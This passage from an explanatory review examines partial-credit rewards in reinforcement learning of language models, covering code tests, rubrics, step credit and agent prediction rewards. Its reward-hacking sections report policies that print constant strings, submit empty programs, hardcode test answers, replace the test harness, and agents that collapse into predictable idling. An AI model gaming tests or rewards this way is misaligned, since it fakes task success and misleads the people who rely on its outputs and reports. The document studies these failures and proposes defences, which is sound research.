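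Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight, but found no benefit. Their policy solved 40.4% of problems with a single program, versus 40.6% under the all-or-nothing reward. The methods differ in two ways that could matter. Li and colleagues sorted tests into three difficulty levels using other models, while Wang and colleagues updated the weights as the policy improved. Wang and colleagues also kept a reward for full success and did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so partial credit would have had less influence in their training. Neither group tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them produced Wang and colleagues' gain.

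### When the policy starts from zero

The strongest evidence for partial credit comes from tasks that the policy never solves at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such tasks from an old computer game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The policy had to write a sorting program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every puzzle in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

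The researchers trained it with GRPO in three ways. The all-or-nothing reward produced no progress, as expected, because every group had equal rewards. The pass-rate reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The third method started with the pass-rate reward as a warm-up, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly until the policy solved almost every puzzle.

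The warm-up barely raised the policy's success rate, but it worked because it made full passes just possible, and the all-or-nothing reward then reinforced them. Each training step sampled 768 programs, so a full-pass rate of 0.01% would give one success about every 13 steps. The pass-rate reward would give that program only slightly more than one that failed a single test, whereas under the all-or-nothing reward it would be the only program in its group of 16 to earn anything, with an advantage of about 3.9.

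A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same sudden rise. In another puzzle family, where the policy had a small chance of success from the start, it improved faster and more steadily with 100 steps of warm-up than with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. But the warm-up failed on a harder family. The pass rate rose a little and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero, so switching to the all-or-nothing reward would have given the policy nothing to learn from.

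Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with training on easier puzzles. They trained the policy on the simplest puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then on the target family. Training on puzzles about recognising patterns in the tape led to near-complete success, but training on puzzles about reading the tape as a number did not. Success depended on whether the intermediate task used the same method as the final one, and the second premise sets a similar requirement for partly correct outputs.

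These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who also tried switching rewards. They used the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 steps, and the final policy solved 40.6% of problems with a single program, the same share as under the all-or-nothing reward alone. This is probably because their policy could already solve many of the problems, so it had little need of partial credit to get its first successes.

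### Credit for intermediate steps

Some tasks have milestones that any solution is likely to pass through. Clay and colleagues used a competition problem that asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and (0, 0) is counted in both, so the answer is 117. A judge looked for five such milestones in the solution, and each further one earned exponentially more credit.

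| Starting policy | Before training | All-or-nothing | Credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here partial credit made a very large difference for the unmodified model and almost none for the model that already succeeded fairly often. In the last case, the average reward rose to about 0.6, but the policy never reached the right answer, so it learned only some of the steps.

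The problem also shows that a starting rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the first premise holds. The unmodified policy began at 3.9% and hardly improved under the all-or-nothing reward, while Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quotation task and reached 99.9%. The result for step credit is close to a best case, since the researchers designed the milestones for a single problem and tested the policy on it. Writing accurate milestones for thousands of problems would be much harder.

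Developers can instead estimate the value of each step automatically. They cut a solution into segments and have the policy complete it several times from each cut. The share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the policy's chance of success from that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate. If a segment raises the share from 1 in 4 to 3 in 4, its credit is +0.5. If the next segment contains a mistake and the share drops to zero, its credit is −0.75.

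This method is meant to show which part of a solution deserves credit. It does not help a policy that starts from zero, because every estimate would then be zero as well. It also needs many extra samples. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues cut each solution at five points and sampled four completions from each point. These completions made up 91% of all the text the policy generated in training.

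On Qwen2.5-1.5B, step credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But for the same number of generated tokens, step credit made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and ended 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because computers can generate many completions at once. Sampling one completion per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal time.

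Singh and colleagues also trained a small predictor to estimate the value of each step without extra completions. It did about as well as ordinary GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, but slightly worse when both had the same training time. They separately tested four versions of step credit based on sampled completions, and none did better than ordinary GRPO with the same training time. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve, so they don't rule out a benefit for larger models or much longer solutions.

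Choosing better prompts also gave more signal and took less compute. The researchers predicted how likely the policy was to solve each prompt and trained on those closest to 50%, where a group of answers is most likely to contain both successes and failures. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Selecting prompts this way generally helped when the policy was more likely to fail the available prompts than to solve them. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same gain, so developers should tune the basic settings before adding either method.

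Pass-rate and instruction rewards avoid this extra work because the verifier already checks every test or instruction. Their main risk is that they move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Choosing a reward

If a partly correct output is useful in itself, partial credit may be closer to the true reward than an all-or-nothing reward. A reply that follows four of five style instructions may still satisfy its reader, but a program that sorts most lists correctly may be worthless. The other considerations in choosing between the two rewards apply when only full success counts.

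Developers can start by sampling the untrained policy on the training prompts, using the group size they plan to train with. If a good share of the groups contain fully correct outputs, the all-or-nothing reward is the better default, because the policy can already learn from its successes. In the experiments on code, partial credit brought no lasting gain in this situation. If successes are rare but not absent, larger groups or easier prompts may supply enough of them without a change to the reward.

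When a policy almost never succeeds, the next thing to check is how its partly correct outputs relate to correct ones. Partial credit is more likely to help when the policy can add the missing requirement to a partly correct output, or when the credit is given for steps that a solution needs. It is riskier when the policy meets one requirement far more often than another and the two call for different kinds of output. In that case, developers can give more weight to the harder requirement or train on a related task first.

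Partial credit should usually be temporary. During the partial-credit warm-up, developers should track the rate of full success, since the partial score can rise while that rate stays at zero. They can switch to the all-or-nothing reward once full successes appear at least every few steps, though clear improvement may then take hundreds of steps. If full successes never appear, a longer warm-up is unlikely to help. Fine-tuning on correct examples may be a better use of computing time, as it was on the quotation task, where it raised the starting success rate enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

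## Partial credit earned without solving the task

Partial credit works as intended only if making progress on the task is the easiest way for the policy to earn it. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters, with an all-or-nothing reward. They were concerned that a policy earning credit for each test might learn to print the answers to the public tests (the examples in the problem statement) or settle for passing the simplest cases. Printing memorised answers earns credit without doing any of the work, whereas a policy that settles for the simplest cases has at least solved those.

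### Programs that only have to run

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in languages with little public code, such as Lua and Fortran. A program earned 1 point if it printed the expected output for every test input. In two further runs on Lua, a program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2 points. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test after training.

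| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

During training, the credit for programs that ran rose faster than the reward for correct programs. Many programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", which the policy often labeled a "draft" answer. The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests. In these trials, the policies learned tricks such as submitting empty programs or writing the expected answers into the code.

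The drop on the Codeforces problems is clearer evidence than the LiveCodeBench results. Three all-or-nothing runs with the same settings scored between 19.87 and 23.00 on LiveCodeBench, so one of the partial-credit runs is within the normal range. The Codeforces comparison has only one all-or-nothing run and 105 problems, but the fixed strings leave little doubt about the cause of the drop.

A short calculation shows when such a program pays. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability $p$, crashes with probability $c$, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. If running without an error earns $b$ points, the honest attempt averages $p + b(1-p-c)$. A program that prints "0" almost never crashes, so it earns $b$. The lazy program therefore earns more whenever

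$$\frac{p}{c} < \frac{b}{1-b}$$

With $b = 0.2$, the right-hand side is one quarter. If 10% of honest attempts succeed and 50% crash, honest attempts average 0.18 points, slightly less than the lazy program's 0.2. On a problem the policy can't solve, the lazy program scores higher on average for any positive $b$, as long as some honest attempts crash.

Under GRPO, lowering $b$ doesn't help in groups with no correct program, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The lazy pattern also earns its credit almost every time, so its exposure can be high even if the policy rarely produces it at first.

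### A reward for printing anything

Sijwali and Saha (2026) propose a more generous reward in *SecureCodeRL*. They had found that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, sometimes because the program computed a value but never printed it. An all-or-nothing reward gives this small mistake the same score as a syntax error. Under their reward, a program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This score makes up 60% of the total reward, and an automatic security check provides the other 40%.

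If every program passes the security check, the formula gives these rewards:

| Program | Score for function | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right method, but a syntax error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Right method, but never prints the answer | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints "0" for every input and passes no test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes every test | 1 | 1.00 |

A program that ignores its input earns about three quarters of the full reward, which is more than a correct program with a missing print statement earns. If we leave out the credit for passing some of the tests, the program that ignores its input earns more on average than real attempts to solve the task whenever those attempts crash more often than they succeed. Developers can check for this before training by scoring an empty program, a constant answer and a copy of the public examples.

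Sijwali and Saha's experiment can't show whether a policy would exploit the reward. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 prompts. In the best version, 60% of programs had valid syntax, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and one program passed at least one test. Two other versions trained with PPO fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. The researchers did not compare their reward with an all-or-nothing reward or count programs that printed useless output.

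The average rewards that Sijwali and Saha report, 0.40 to 0.41, don't show this either. The staged formula would give an average of at least 0.47 with 60% valid syntax, so the reported figures are probably the average share of tests passed. Sijwali and Saha describe the work as a pilot study and list the missing comparisons as future work.

### Evidence that gaming can be rare or unprofitable

Credit for passing tests is harder to earn than credit for producing code that runs. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive programming with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed and a penalty for code that did not compile. They inspected 700 of a trained model's outputs on a benchmark and found hacks in 60. Of these, 56 contained memorised answers to the example inputs, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. All but one of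 the 60 programs failed every hidden test, and that one also contained a correct algorithm, so the hacks added almost nothing to the benchmark score.

The model produced these outputs after training, so they don't show how much reward such programs earned during it. A program with memorised example answers would earn partial credit if the training tests included those examples. Wu and colleagues also saw the policy occasionally exploit edge cases for partial reward late in training. They did not report how common hacks were before reinforcement learning, so the hacking may have come from earlier training.

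Gaming may have done less damage in Wu and colleagues' experiment than in Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' because the starting policy was better at the task, so honest attempts earned more reward. Wu and colleagues' models solved more than half of the benchmark problems before reinforcement learning, while Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' Qwen3-4B solved 11% of its LiveCodeBench problems in Lua. Wu and colleagues' reward also gave nothing for printing "0" unless "0" was the right answer to some test.

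Partial credit also helps when some tests are wrong. Wu and colleagues estimate that their method of generating expected outputs gets about 5.3% of them wrong. If these errors were independent, a correct program would fail at least one of 20 tests about 66% of the time and earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. Under the pass-rate reward, its average reward would be about 0.95. The difference is smaller if the mistakes cluster in a few problems.

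In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two rewards on coding problems where the policy could replace the function that ran the tests. Hacking became dominant slightly later with the pass-rate reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. Policies trained with that reward found the hack just as early but took longer to adopt it. By the end of training, the amount of hacking was about the same with both rewards.

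The delay probably occurs because partly correct programs raise the group's average reward. Suppose one program in a group of eight hacks the tests and earns 1, while the other seven are honest failures. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the hack has an advantage of +2.65. If the honest programs earn between 0.2 and 0.6 for the tests they pass, with an average of 0.4, the advantage falls to about +2.15, which still strongly reinforces the hack.

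This comparison addresses a different risk from the one the lazy programs pose. Replacing the tests earns full reward under either design, so the experiment shows that partial credit gives little protection against this kind of hack. It does not establish whether partial credit creates easier hacks.

### Rubrics that reward half an answer

A rubric gives partial credit by design, because the reward is a weighted sum of separate criteria. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, each criterion was all-or-nothing. Judges were instructed to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer met every part, but the training judges often marked it as met when the answer did not.

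The researchers examined 53,447 cases from four training runs in which the training judge had newly credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. A language model described each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, usually one of two required elements. In another 34.6%, the training judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

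Giving full credit for half a criterion is worse than deliberately giving partial credit. Suppose a criterion worth 2 points requires an answer to state a drug's dose and warn about kidney disease. If the judge gives 2 points for the dose alone, the policy gains nothing by adding the warning. With two separate criteria worth 1 point each, adding the warning would earn another point. Splitting criteria this way might therefore help, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

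A stronger training judge made about one seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. The errors also affected quality. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

The policy can also earn rubric points easily even when the judge makes no mistakes. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer met by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the answer to be correct or to leave something out. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the rise adds about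 13 percentage points to the rubric score and the fall subtracts about 0.2.

Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This may be why judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers, though Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. Developers could test the explanation by giving more weight to correctness or adding criteria that penalise specific faults, then training again.

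### Agents that learned to be predictable

Even very small amounts of partial credit can dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Agents earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received a small reward based on how much its prediction score had changed since the previous step.

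If $\Phi_t$ is the prediction score at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to

$$\sum_t 0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = 0.1\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0) \leq 0.1$$

Predictions could therefore never earn more than 1% of the reward for a success. Yet models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended with perfect predictions and no successes. Their success rates first reached zero at training steps 30, 85 and 65, respectively. The agents had drifted towards familiar situations where they could easily predict what came next, and stayed there until they had used all 50 of their allowed steps. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

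The cause was again GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all four attempts in a group fail, they have the same task reward, so most of the remaining variation comes from the predictions. The division then makes these small differences count as much as differences in task reward would, whatever the weight of the prediction reward. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agent's final success rate was 0% or 1% each time. The problem also grew during training, because fewer successes meant more groups in which only the predictions differed.

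This failure is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the total reward still favoured solving the task even though the normalised updates did not. A collapsed agent earns at most about 0.1 points per attempt, while one that succeeds half the time averages about 5.

Wang tested several changes with the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
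| Ordinary GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, withdrawn early in training | 40.1% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups with no success | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Withdrawing the reward early also prevented the collapse, but withdrawing it more slowly was too late, and the agent never recovered. Partial credit used as a temporary warm-up therefore has to end before the policy stops succeeding.

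Most of these results come from a single run, and each evaluation used only 32 attempts, so small differences mean little. The collapse is well supported. It occurred in all eleven runs that kept this reward and the ordinary division throughout, not counting runs in a synthetic environment, where the agent stalled instead.

### Designs that limit cheap credit

One way to make partial credit less attractive is to reduce it most for outputs far from correct. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a "squared-incentive" reward to train models with 4 billion parameters to revise their own programs. The simplest such reward is the square of the share of tests passed. A program that passes 3 of 10 tests then earns 0.09 instead of 0.3, and going from nine tests to ten adds 0.19 instead of 0.1.

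Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, instead let a verifier set the main reward and a reward model adjust it within narrow limits. Their method, HERO, separates the outputs that the verifier accepts from those it rejects. Within each group, let $u$ be the position of an output's reward-model score between the lowest (0) and the highest (1). The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects the output} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

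With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, rejected outputs receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so a rejected answer can't outrank an accepted one, however persuasive it is. This holds only if $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1.

To compare the designs, take a program that passes 3 of 10 tests by printing memorised answers. Its group also contains one fully correct program and six that pass no tests. Suppose the reward model gives the memorising program a score of 2 and the six failures scores of −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. In the last column, another failure that scores 0 replaces the correct program.

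| Reward | Memorising program's reward | Its advantage with a correct program in the group | Its advantage without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.3 | +0.41 | +2.65 |
| Squared share | 0.09 | −0.14 | +2.65 |
| HERO | 0.05 | −0.18 | +1.04 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |

Squaring the share and HERO both discourage the memorising program when the group contains a correct one. When no program is correct, squaring doesn't change the memorising program's advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the original scale. Under HERO, the reward model's scores then determine the ranking, so training reinforces whichever wrong programs score higher. Without the division, the memorising program's lead over the group average would be 0.26 under the plain share, 0.08 under the squared share and 0.06 under HERO. Both designs therefore work better with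 an algorithm that omits this division.

Tao and colleagues developed HERO for mathematics, where strict answer checkers often reject correct answers. On 250 problems with answers that are hard to check, one rule-based checker accepted 10.1% of correct answers and 0.3% of wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones. Simply mixing the two signals made training unstable.

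A 4-billion-parameter model that Tao and colleagues trained with HERO scored 66.3 on hard-to-check problems, compared with 57.1 when trained with only the verifier and 54.6 with only the reward model. The result shows that limited credit from a reward model can help when the verifier misses many correct answers. The experiment doesn't test whether HERO resists a policy that has learned to fool the reward model on problems the policy can't solve.

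Developers can also keep the policy from choosing its own progress markers. Wang's agents both made the predictions and chose the actions that made them easy to get right. If a separate model lists the milestones of a task before training, the policy can't replace them with easier ones. However, the policy could still mention a milestone without reaching it, and a lenient judge might give credit, as the judges did with compound criteria.

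The markers also have to measure real progress. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied by the same amount and that the agent could not influence. The agent then had no incentive to be predictable, and it did not collapse. But GRPO still amplified the noise whenever every attempt failed, and the agent's success rate was only 23.4%, less than half that of ordinary GRPO.
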